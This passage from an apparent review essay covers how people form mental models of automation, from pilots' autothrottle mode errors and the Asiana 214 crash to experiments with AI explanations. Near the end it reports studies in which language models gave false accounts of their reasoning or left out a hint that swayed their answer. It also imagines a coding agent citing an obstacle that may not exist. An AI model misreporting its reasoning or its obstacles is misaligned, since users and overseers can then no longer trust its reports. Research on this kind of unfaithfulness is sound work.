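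Zhang and colleagues' study of teachers built the test and the ratings around the same four topics. 288 teachers gave complete answers, rating their agreement with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." Correlations between parts of the test and parts of the ratings ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, which is higher than Verí's estimate but still low. Part of the reason may be that the questions still differed somewhat, since a teacher can be right about being able to recognise an AI device and know nothing about a chatbot's temperature setting.

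Zhang and colleagues also sorted the teachers into six profiles, including some who overestimated their knowledge and some who underestimated it. Such labels can be misleading. If everyone, whatever they know, guesses that they would score better than 60% of people, someone who scores better than 20% will look overconfident by 40 points and someone who scores better than 90% will look underconfident by 30, although both judged themselves in the same way. For this reason, *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which compares Canadian adults' test results with how they thought they did, does not subtract one from the other. When ratings and scores are only weakly related, some people will always have high ratings and low scores, and others the reverse.

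Test scores also seem to predict people's performance better than self-ratings do. Verí describes a study in which scores on GLAT, a 20-question test about generative AI, were a better predictor of how well people performed tasks with an AI system than their ratings of their own skill with ChatGPT.

But a test about AI in general doesn't measure someone's mental model of a particular system. Verí found no validated test that covers everything involved in supervising an AI agent, such as setting its permissions and checking that it has done what it reports. A programmer could get full marks on AICOS and still wrongly believe that a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore.

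## Pilots and drivers using real automation

A questionnaire can show that someone has a false belief about a system, but not whether the belief will cause problems. Often it won't, because a rough idea of how the automation works is enough in ordinary conditions. To find out which false beliefs matter, researchers have studied pilots and drivers using automation in aircraft, cars and realistic simulators.

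### The same action in two modes

Many of these mistakes involve modes. In a *mode error*, someone does what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. *Mode confusion* means losing track of which mode is active. In an *automation surprise*, the automation does something its user did not expect. Mode confusion often leads to surprises, but a pilot who knows which mode is active can still be surprised if they are wrong about what it does.

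Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a takeoff in a Boeing 737-300. The pilot pushes the thrust levers forward and presses a button, and the autothrottle takes over moving the levers. Its mode then changes at 64 knots without any action by the pilot.

| Speed | Mode | What the autothrottle does | If the pilot pulls the levers back |
|---|---|---|---|
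| Below 64 knots | N1 | pushes the levers to takeoff thrust | it pushes them forward again |
| 64 knots and above | THR HOLD | leaves the levers where they are | they stay back |

If something goes wrong at 40 knots and the pilot decides to stop, pulling back the levers and braking isn't enough, because the engines will power up again unless the pilot also disconnects the autothrottle. At 70 knots, pulling back the levers works without this step. A program like Rushby's could find this trap from a description of the autothrottle.

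### What surprises airline pilots

In the late 1980s, Wiener surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757, another highly automated aircraft. Among those with more than a year's experience on it, about 55% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% that it had modes and features they didn't understand. These ratings don't show what the surprises were, so Sarter and Woods asked 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe theirs. Of 887 pilots, 135 replied, and those 135 had flown the aircraft for an average of 944 hours.

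Most of the surprises involved the flight management system, a computer that can fly a route the pilots have entered. The largest group of reports concerned how it plans and flies climbs and descents. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they didn't update the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have started, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 before they worked out why. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. This set off an air traffic control alert, and the speed rose to the aircraft's limit.

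Another 28 reports concerned mode changes the pilots hadn't asked for. For example, if a pilot chooses a rate of climb too steep to maintain a safe speed, the system switches to a different mode to protect the speed, and the rate of climb can change dramatically. A further 54 reports concerned entries that the computer rejected. The airline was flying with three versions of the software, which required different formats for the same altitude restriction, so what a pilot had learned on one aircraft could be wrong on another.

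Fewer than one pilot in six replied, and those with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, so the counts don't show how common each surprise is. Pilots also can't report gaps in their knowledge that they have never noticed.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews in training for the 737-300. The crews picked up the basics within a few sessions, but even in the last sessions many pilots had trouble with complex or unfamiliar situations. Some had what psychologists call *inert knowledge*. They could describe what the autothrottle does in a normal takeoff but couldn't apply this to an aborted one.

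### Testing pilots in a simulator

To look for gaps that pilots didn't know they had, Sarter and Woods designed a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. They included events and questions to bring up each problem from the survey and the training sessions. Fourteen of the 20 participants were experienced on the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control. When there wasn't time to stage an event, the researchers described it during a quiet part of the flight and asked what would happen.

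Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse on questions about less ordinary situations.

| What pilots had to say or explain | Correct, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How to abort a takeoff at 40 knots, including disconnecting the autothrottle | 4 |
| Both of the main autothrottle indications during takeoff | 5 |
| The altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
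| All three ways to leave the approach mode | 3 |
| How the system holds its target speed in one common type of descent | 9 |

The aborted takeoff shows why a single score can be hard to interpret. Sixteen pilots left out the step of disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked whether they would do it, three realised their mistake, so they had the knowledge but hadn't used it. Two others weren't sure and suggested holding the levers back by hand, just in case. Of the four pilots who gave the right answer unprompted, three could explain why the step was necessary, while the fourth thought it was standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it.

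The approach mode follows radio beams down to the runway. If air traffic control suddenly tells a pilot to turn away from another aircraft, the pilot has to get out of this mode quickly. Seven pilots knew no way to do it, and another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't. Six thought they could cancel the mode by pressing its button again, which doesn't work and would have lost them time in a real emergency.

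The experienced pilots and the trainees differed clearly on only three tasks. On one of these, all six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots couldn't say what the system does if the chosen rate of climb is too steep. Five of the experienced pilots also turned on the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft didn't descend. With only six trainees, the study could have missed moderate benefits of experience, but it shows that pilots can still have important gaps in their understanding after a thousand hours of experience.

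Sarter and Woods think gaps in pilots' knowledge last because pilots get by with a few familiar methods and seldom meet situations that would expose what they don't know. The displays also do little to help them discover a mistake. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The pilots mostly lacked knowledge of how the system responds in different situations, which is a functional model in the earlier sense. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* argues that pilots need to know how the automation interacts with its environment, but not the intricacies of its engineering. However, the study may overstate some of the gaps, because the pilots only described how they would abort the takeoff and may have left out steps they would carry out by habit.

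### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 operating as Asiana Airlines flight 214 struck a seawall while approaching San Francisco. Three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes what happened in NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*:

1. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying it wanted to descend faster. He selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, which flies towards the altitude selected on the control panel.
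2. The selected altitude was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb.
3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it doesn't control the aircraft's speed.
4. He lowered the nose to descend. Neither he, the pilot monitoring him nor an observer in the cockpit noticed the autothrottle's new mode.

At 500 feet the aircraft had slowed to the correct approach speed of 137 knots, but the engines were still at idle and the speed kept falling. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to abandon the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer climb away.

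NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01* (2014) states that the pilot misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle interact to control speed in flight level change mode, what happens when a pilot overrides the autothrottle in that mode, and how the autothrottle switches itself on. The investigators concluded that his "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic" led him to turn off automatic speed control without meaning to.

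The NTSB's statement of the crash's probable cause has four parts: the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, the crew's inadequate monitoring of the speed, and their delay in abandoning the landing. The NTSB also lists contributing factors, including fatigue, poor supervision, and complexities in the automation that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The pilot's misunderstanding explains the deactivation of speed control, but the crew could still have saved the aircraft if they had been watching the speed.

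### Learning the limits of adaptive cruise control

Drivers usually get far less training than pilots. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has chosen and slows the car to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in.

*Effects of Preliminary Information about Adaptive Cruise Control on Trust and the Mental Model* reports an experiment in which Beggiato and Krems gave three matched groups, 51 people in total, different descriptions of the same system. One group read a realistic description that included all the system's potential failures, another read an idealised description that mentioned none, and the third read a wrong description that included problems the system didn't have. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway in a simulator three times over six weeks.

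With experience, all three groups' mental models became more like those of the group that had read the realistic description. The group that had read the idealised description learned about the omitted problems by encountering them, but their trust in the system fell and did not recover. Trust rose steadily in the group that had read about these problems beforehand. It also rose in the group that had read about invented problems, but from a lower starting point. The invented problems tended to fade from people's mental models when they never happened.

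Real problems can fade in the same way. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, a later study on real roads by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, had 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drive the same route ten times over two months. The drivers tended to forget limitations they didn't encounter. Drivers can't tell a rare limitation from an invented one until they encounter it. For example, if a car's system can follow moving vehicles but doesn't react to stationary ones, a driver who has only followed moving traffic may come to expect it to stop for a queue at a red light.

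In both studies, the researchers chose the route, which determined the limitations people could learn about. People who have owned such a car for years will have had different experiences. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, a 2015 study of 26 people, points out that many studies had tested only people who had never used the system.

Owners also misunderstand the systems in their own cars. For *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2018), McDonald, Carney and McGehee surveyed people who had recently bought cars with driver assistance. Nearly 80% of those with blind-spot monitoring didn't know its limitations or overestimated its ability to detect things such as bicycles or very fast vehicles. Nearly 40% didn't know the limitations of forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking or confused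 the two. Forward-collision warning only alerts the driver, so someone who mixes them up may expect the car to brake when it won't.

These percentages combine people who knew they didn't know with people who were confidently wrong. The second group is probably in more danger, because a driver who is unsure whether the car will brake has a reason to brake. A single survey also can't show whether owners correct their mistakes, so researchers have to return to the same people. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022) followed new users of adaptive cruise control through their first six months of ownership.

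### Who is driving?

Engineers classify cars by how much of the driving they automate, from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver can do something else until the car signals them to take over. A driver who mistakes a Level 2 car for a Level 3 car might start reading when they still need to watch the road.

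Novakazi (2025), in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, reanalysed four studies to find out how drivers understand such systems:

| Study | People or cars | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Online survey in Germany, Spain, the US and China | 2,120 drivers | Levels 1 and 2 |
| Seven months of recorded driving, then interviews | 132 cars, 12 interviews | Levels 1 and 2 |
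| Drives near San Francisco, with interviews | 20 people | Levels 2 and 4 |
| Drives in Gothenburg, with interviews | 16 people | Levels 2 and 3 |

Novakazi found that drivers try to work out when they can use the system, what the car does, and what they themselves should do, rather than organising what they know by level of automation. In Gothenburg, many people didn't see the point of having two levels, because they thought they always had to supervise the car. This mistake is fairly safe, though it means they miss the main benefit of Level 3. In San Francisco, one participant found it "kind of ambiguous" how much responsibility the car would take.

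Drivers also judged what the system could do from how well it drove. They thought it was more capable when they had less to do themselves. One Gothenburg participant praised the car for detecting another vehicle joining the motorway and slowing down smoothly to let it in. Another said that as long as you trust the car, you can use it almost anywhere. In the survey, too, drivers often reported using their systems in conditions the manufacturers hadn't designed them for.

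The Gothenburg and San Francisco studies used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person does some of what participants believe the automation is doing. This lets researchers study reactions to cars that aren't on sale, but some of the skill that impressed participants may have been the hidden person's. Ideas from outside the car also matter. One participant in the Gothenburg study believed they had read about the second system, though it was a prototype built only for that study.

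Novakazi grouped drivers' comments into themes and did not score them against a reference model, so the analysis shows what drivers think about better than how often they are wrong. It gives no rate of mode confusion and doesn't show which kinds of understanding lead to safer driving. Novakazi cites a survey by Seppelt and colleagues in which people could tell driver assistance from full automation but had difficulty with the levels in between. Novakazi also cites a simulator study by Feldhütter and colleagues in which mode confusion was a particular problem when the car switched modes.

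### General knowledge and the situation at hand

A driver can know the difference between Level 2 and Level 3 and not realise that the car has just switched from one to the other. Seppelt and Victor therefore distinguish two kinds of mental model. A person's *general* mental model is what they know about a system from manuals, advertising and experience, and their *applied* mental model is their understanding of what the system is doing now. The pilots who knew how the autothrottle worked but didn't think to disconnect it had a better general model than applied model.

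In *From Concept to Action*, Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2024) propose an experiment that would measure both. Before driving, people would arrange concepts into a diagram of how the automated car works, which would show their general model. They would then drive in a simulator that switches between Levels 0, 2 and 3, and play games on their phones when allowed. Shortly before each switch, the researchers would pause the simulation and ask what was happening and what would happen next. They would also record where people looked, how quickly they reacted, and how they braked and steered.

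The proposal had no results yet, but the design would let researchers check whether people with better general models also understand the current situation and drive more safely. However, if the simulation always pauses just before a switch, people may learn to expect one. The questions during a pause also test attention as well as understanding, so someone who knows exactly what Level 3 means will still fail if they were absorbed in a game and missed the switch.

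### Finding the cause of an error

Studying real use is a good way to find out which mistakes matter. Many of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied couldn't explain a type of descent that US airlines rarely used, but it is much more dangerous not to know how to stop the engines powering up during an aborted takeoff. Accidents and reported surprises can also reveal problems that a test writer wouldn't think to ask about.

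It is much harder to tell why somebody made a mistake. On flight 214, three pilots missed the change to HOLD. A pilot who understood HOLD perfectly could have missed the change by not looking, and seeing it would not have helped a pilot who didn't know what HOLD meant. A wrong mental model can also cause inattention, because someone who thinks the autothrottle is controlling the speed has less reason to check it. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, and the pilot's misunderstanding may have contributed to the expectancy and the reliance on automation.

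Recording people's eye movements only partly solves this problem. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that someone can look at an indication without taking it in or understanding it, and can be aware of information they haven't looked at directly.

Displays can be at fault too. In their simulator study, Sarter and Woods switched off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. On the main display, this only made some markings disappear, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking at that display. The researchers then asked what the failure would do, and only about half the pilots knew. The delay suggests a poor display and the wrong answers suggest a poor mental model, but the researchers could not have distinguished these problems by observing the pilots' behaviour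 alone.

Changing the display but not the training can provide better evidence. Sarter and Woods describe an aircraft in which pilots use the same window to set either a rate or an angle of descent. A setting of 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees, so pilots have to check a separate indication to know which is active. If pilots in a simulator confused the two settings less often when the window also showed the units, the original display would be at least part of the cause. Researchers could then ask the pilots who still chose the wrong one what they thought each setting did.

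## Experiments with explanations for people without technical training

Researchers can test an explanation much as they would test a cockpit display, by giving different versions to different people and comparing their resulting mental models. But the review *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) notes that researchers often evaluate methods for explaining AI only from a technical standpoint, without involving users. A technical evaluation can establish that an explanation accurately describes how the AI works, but not that it helps people understand the AI.

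### Teaching people how a music recommender works

In 2012, Kulesza and colleagues tested a lesson about AuPair, an internet radio service they had built. Listeners started a station by naming an artist and could then adjust it by rating songs, saying what was wrong with a song (too mellow, for instance), or telling the system which descriptive words to prefer or avoid.

Sixty-two people completed the study, and only one reported any familiarity with computer science. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on using the controls, and thirty people, assigned at random, also had a 15-minute lesson on how AuPair works. For example, everyone heard that a station plays music by similar artists, but only the lesson group learned that AuPair finds them by comparing the words people use to describe each artist, giving distinctive words more weight than common ones. This is usable knowledge in Kieras and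 Bovair's sense, because a listener can infer from it that "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than "oldies".

Participants then used AuPair on their own for five days. Just after the training and again at the end, they answered six multiple-choice questions about which of four actions would best achieve a goal, such as getting more music by artists like the Beatles. They also reported how many of the answers they could rule out, which gave a confidence value from 1 to 4. Kulesza and colleagues calculated:

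soundness score = sum of (correctness × confidence) over the six questions

Correctness is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so scores run from −24 to +24. This score differs from soundness as defined earlier, which is the share of a person's beliefs that are true. Someone who guesses all six answers and someone who is certain of all six both score 0 if they get three right. However, leaving confidence out of the calculation gave nearly identical results.

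The lesson group scored significantly higher both times. Neither group's average changed significantly over the five days, so simply using AuPair didn't teach people much about how it worked. But it did make the other group more confident, raising their average rating of their own accuracy from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost level with the lesson group's 5.3.

Only the listener can judge whether a station plays the right music, so Kulesza and colleagues measured success by asking people how satisfied they were with their playlists and whether adjusting them had been worth the effort. Neither the lesson nor the final soundness score predicted satisfaction. People whose scores had improved more were somewhat more likely to think the effort worthwhile, but improvement explained only 7% of the variation in answers. Improvement also explained 6% of the variation in satisfaction, but that link just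 missed statistical significance. The paper's abstract overstates it by presenting it as significant.

Improvement is also an awkward measure, since people who start with a low score have more room to improve. Within the lesson group, those who adjusted their stations more also improved more. Kulesza and colleagues think growing understanding helped people adjust the system, but people who already knew the basics may have learned more from each adjustment. The music library was also limited to songs by about 5,300 artists, so someone could understand AuPair well and still not hear what they wanted.

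People who took the lesson found AuPair no more mentally demanding than people who had only the tutorial did. Over the five days, 22 of the 30 who took the lesson became more confident about using unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the 32 who had only the tutorial.

### How truthful and how complete an explanation should be

In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues tested written explanations of a music recommender that used the 15 most similar listeners to choose artists and 100 decision trees to choose songs. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs with explanation sheets in front of them. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it.

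| Explanation | Reason for each song | Similar listeners shown | Chart of the whole process | Certainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sound, very complete | examples from the 100 trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| Medium on both | one tree imitating the 100 | 10 | no | yes |
| Very sound, less complete | examples from the 100 trees | 5 | no | no |
| Less sound, very complete | a tree with a single question | 15 | yes | yes |

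In the experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, people with the fullest explanation got three of the four highest scores for their mental models, and most people with the medium one scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium explanation to work best, because the fullest one might overwhelm people. People with sound but less complete explanations also did badly. They spent a lot of time on the complicated sheets about individual songs and expressed more uncertainty about how the system worked.

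Simplifying the reason for each song to one feature caused a different problem. One person in that group couldn't understand why the sheets kept listing only loudness. People in this group gave the three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations. They also doubted that the explanations were complete, although theirs were among the most complete.

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness, but with four or five people in each group, the evidence is only suggestive. The scoring may also have favoured complete explanations, because it counted correct statements minus incorrect ones, and a fuller sheet gave people more correct statements to repeat. People given the one-feature sheets could correctly describe how the system chose songs only if they disbelieved what the sheets told them.

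All 17 people assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. They did so even though everyone had a complete list of its inputs.

### "Why" and "why not"

Kulesza and colleagues varied completeness by adding or removing types of information that Lim and Dey had identified, such as a system's inputs, its overall process and the reasons for a particular decision. Lim, Dey and Avrahami had compared some of these types in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009). They showed more than 200 people examples of what a sensor-based system did, gave them different explanations and tested how well they understood the system.

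"Why" explanations, which give the reasons for what the system did, led to better understanding and more trust. People who learned why the system had *not* done something else understood it less well, though they still performed adequately.

A hypothetical example shows why this might happen. Suppose a display on a manager's door turns red only if she is both typing and talking. The explanation "It is red because she is typing and talking" gives the whole rule. "It is not red because she isn't talking" is also true, but a reader could conclude from it that talking alone turns the display red.

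### Two explanations of a game-playing agent

If more complete explanations are better, two explanations together should work better than either one alone. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*. The 124 participants, who had no training in AI, watched an agent play a simple strategy game that the researchers had built. The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives points for the results.

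One explanation was a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the game that the agent is supposedly paying attention to. The other was a set of bars showing how many points of each type the agent expected from each possible action. The agent always chooses the action with the highest expected total, and the bars split this total into its parts:

expected total for an action = sum of the expected points of each type

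Suppose the agent predicts that attacking in the north will earn 90 points for damaging the enemy and lose 50 for damage to its own side. In the south, it predicts a gain of 60 and a loss of 10. The totals are 40 and 50, so it attacks in the south. Someone who sees only the totals learns that the south scores slightly higher. The bars for each gain and loss also show that the agent is predicted to do less damage there but suffer much less. They don't show how the neural network arrived at its estimates.

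One group saw the maps, one saw the bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decision points, people predicted the agent's next action and gave their reasons. At the end, they described how the agent worked. Only the group with both explanations described it significantly better than the group with neither. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), an earlier paper on the experiment, also compares everyone who saw the bars with everyone who didn't, and finds a significant benefit. The benefit of the maps was weaker and not significant.

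People who saw both explanations reported a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group.

Saliency maps have had mixed results elsewhere too. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted the moves of an agent playing Pac-Man equally well from maps and from ordinary screenshots. A screenshot is already quite informative when the agent plays like a sensible person. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps for image classifiers, found that the maps sometimes improved people's performance but quite often made no difference or even worsened it.

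### First impressions

The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses can also matter. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021), Nourani and colleagues had people check whether cooks were following kitchen rules, using an AI tool that recognises activities in cooking videos. Some rules involved activities the tool recognised well, and others involved ones it recognised badly. The researchers varied which rules came first and whether people saw explanations.

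People who first saw the tool's strengths formed a more accurate idea of what it was good at, but they relied on it too much and made more errors. Those who first saw its weaknesses underestimated it but made fewer errors, because they relied more on their own judgement. Starting an introduction with a system's best features could therefore give people a better mental model but also lead them to make more errors.

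### Showing people what doesn't matter

Most explanations point to what affected a decision. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) describes a *counterfactual explanation* as one that gives the smallest changes to the input that would alter the output. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that a higher income would have led to approval. But that explanation doesn't rule out that skin colour also affected the decision.

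Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, tried the opposite approach. An "alterfactual" explanation changes the irrelevant features as much as possible and shows that the decision stays the same. They tested it on 113 people with an imaginary AI that judged whether ancient documents were forgeries. Its rules, which participants had to work out, were:

- A document of up to 50 words is a forgery.
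- A document of 51 to 150 words is a forgery if the parchment is light or medium, but not if it is dark.
- Any longer document is authentic.

The year of creation never mattered. For a dark, 40-word document from 150 BC, which the AI would call a forgery, the two explanations were:

| | Original | Counterfactual | Alterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 40 | 51 | 40 |
| Parchment | dark | dark | light |
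| Year | 150 BC | 150 BC | AD 200 |
| Verdict | forgery | authentic | forgery |

Different groups saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals, both or neither. They predicted the verdict on eight documents and then rated how relevant each feature was. The alterfactual group rated relevance more accurately than every other group, mainly because they understood parchment colour better. The group that saw both did worse than the group that saw only alterfactuals, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

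Mertes and colleagues report that the groups' predictions did not differ significantly. However, their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, not the 0.217 printed beside it, so the difference may have been borderline significant.

A bigger problem is that people who were assigned an explanation but never clicked to see it were moved to the no-explanation group. Judging from the analysis of satisfaction, only 45 people were left in the three explanation groups, compared with about 85 if participants had been split evenly. The no-explanation group therefore included many people who hadn't bothered to look, so its lower scores may partly reflect less effort. The three explanation groups may also have lost different kinds of people.

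Alterfactuals can also mislead. In the example, changing the parchment makes no difference because the document is short. A reader who concluded that the AI ignores parchment would be wrong about documents of 51 to 150 words and would omit a correct arrow from a causal graph.

### Reviews and experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li, Peters and one other author, 2026) reviews 107 experiments on how people respond to AI explanations and reports conflicting results. Explanations improved people's performance on a task in some experiments, but made no difference or did harm in others, for reasons such as information overload. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) also describes the evidence on people's decisions as conflicting.

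Some of the conflict may come from differences in what researchers count as understanding. In their review, Reinhard and colleagues list both self-ratings and objective measures, such as knowledge tests and predictions of the AI's behaviour, and the two kinds can give different results. They also note that many experiments use mock-ups instead of working AI systems. This gives researchers full control over what the supposed AI does, as it did for the forgery detector, but it also makes the explanation correct by design, which isn't guaranteed with a real neural network.

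Only two of the 107 experiments combined explanations to increase their effect, and one was Anderson and colleagues'. Revealing the details in stages might reduce the overload they found. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) compares summaries with detailed explanations of the data behind an AI system, shown either all at once or step by step. People who got the details in stages took in much more content than those who got summaries, but reported a similar mental load. Details shown all at once didn't consistently lead to better critiques than a summary. The study measured the quality of people's critiques, not their mental models, so the benefit for understanding is still a guess.

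Another approach, proposed in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) for software that detects fake product reviews, is to build explanations on what users already believe. Highlighting suspicious words helps little because genuine and fake reviews often use the same words. The proposed method combines a description of the trained classifier with users' ideas about how people write and spot fake reviews. This should make explanations easier to follow, but users will also easily accept a wrong explanation if it fits what they already believe.

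### Explain the mechanism or the benefit?

Advice for product designers is often the opposite of what these experiments seem to suggest. *Mental Models*, a chapter of Google PAIR's People + AI Guidebook, advises product teams to "explain the benefit, not the technology". Its template for introducing a product covers what it is, how it will help, what it can't yet do, how it will change, and how the user can improve it.

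The guidebook's reasoning is that technical explanations can be intimidating and boring, and that many people would rather start by trying the product. Some evidence supports this. Practised users can operate many devices without knowing how they work. People using the simple control panel that Staderman studied were fastest without a diagram. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people a price model's formula made them worse at correcting a bad estimate.

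The evidence for explaining the mechanism comes from Kieras and Bovair's experiments and from Kulesza and colleagues' 15-minute lesson. The lesson gave people a lasting advantage in choosing the right action, but it didn't make them more satisfied with their music. A company has little reason to offer such a lesson if it only wants satisfied customers, but more reason if it needs them to correct the system.

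Neither study compared a description of the mechanism with a description of the benefits. The group without the lesson had learned how to use AuPair's controls, which is more than a list of benefits. A fair test would give one group the guidebook's template and another a short description of the mechanism, then ask both to predict what the product will do and to deal with its mistakes.

The two positions are closer than the slogan makes them sound, because Google PAIR also warns that hiding how a product works can confuse users and break their trust. It asks teams to identify which details users need and recommends offering more to those who want it. One of its examples is a tool that tags friends in photos but misses some taken from behind. People who know this can predict a failure without knowing anything about image recognition.

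A list of limits is less helpful in situations it doesn't cover. If the tool also missed people in masks, this would surprise a user who knew only that it missed people photographed from behind, while a user who knew that it compares faces could predict both failures. The best reason to explain a mechanism is that one causal link can replace a long list of warnings. An explanation can usually leave out links that don't help the user predict or do anything.

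### Convincing but false explanations

People who believe a clear and plausible but false explanation will have a false mental model, and may be more confident in it than people given no explanation are in theirs. *Beware the Rationalization Trap* describes two goals for explanations of language models, which are to characterise the model's behaviour faithfully and to increase users' understanding and trust. A false explanation fails the first goal but can still increase trust if people find it persuasive.

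Saliency maps carry this risk even if the map is accurate, because the viewer has to come up with the explanation. If a map highlights the score in a video game, a viewer might conclude that the agent keeps track of its score. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers' own explanations based on such maps were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They concluded that the maps are better for suggesting explanations than for providing them, and recommended turning each explanation into a hypothesis and changing the game to test it. In this example, a researcher could change the displayed score and see whether the agent plays differently.

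Language models are a harder case because they can write fluent accounts of their own reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compared one such account with the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the size of the sum while another calculated its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

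The reply explains addition well but is wrong about how the model got its answer. A user couldn't tell this from the answer, since both methods give 95. The model had presumably learned to describe addition from people's explanations, and it had separately learned to add.

In a second test, reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation can still leave out what influenced the answer.

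Newer models have replaced all three and may have different rates, but the problem remains. Lindsey reports that newer models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. A model that does this has to reconstruct any account of its solution afterwards, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do.

Users can still test some of these explanations by changing the supposed cause. If a coding agent says it can't read a harmless file because the file is listed in .gitignore, the user can take the file off the list and ask again. If the agent still can't read it, the list was not the only obstacle, and may not have been one at all.

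### A worked example

The recommender from Kulesza and colleagues' 2013 study is a good system to explain, because its designers documented every stage. Here is a version for a listener who has never programmed:

> You named five artists. The program searched the listening records of about 200,000 people and found the 15 whose favourite artists best match your list. It then collected popular songs by other artists that those 15 people often play. From these, it picked songs whose combination of measurements, such as tempo, loudness and energy, is typical of what those 15 people play. It has no information about the lyrics or the singer's voice. If you name different artists, it may find different listeners and recommend different songs.

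The explanation conveys these causal links:

your artists → the 15 listeners
the 15 listeners → the artists considered
the 15 listeners → the combinations the program looks for
a song's measurements → whether the program picks it

The explanation also rules out a direct effect of lyrics or voice on the choice, because everyone in the study imagined one. Lyrics can still affect the choice indirectly, since the 15 listeners may play some songs for their words. The explanation includes the word "combination" because some participants thought a single feature, such as loudness, had determined the choice.

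Several links are missing:

| Omitted link | What the listener can't work out |
|---|---|
| 15 people who play none of your artists → the combinations the program looks for | that the program also learns from music unlike yours |
| a song's popularity → whether the program considers it | that only an artist's 25 most popular songs have a chance |
| each measurement → a higher or lower chance of being picked | whether a faster song is more likely to appear |
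| votes of the 100 decision trees → the order of the songs | why one song comes before another |

The explanation mentions "popular songs" but doesn't give the popularity cut-off, which a listener who loves obscure album tracks would need to understand why those tracks never appear. The cut-off is worth adding and takes one more sentence. The effect of tempo is harder to state because it depends on the other measurements and on the 15 listeners, so any simple rule would be false for many people. The explanation can leave out the votes, since the listener has no control that affects them, but an engineer trying to find out why the program ranks songs badly would have to start with them.

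## Whether the methods agree with one another

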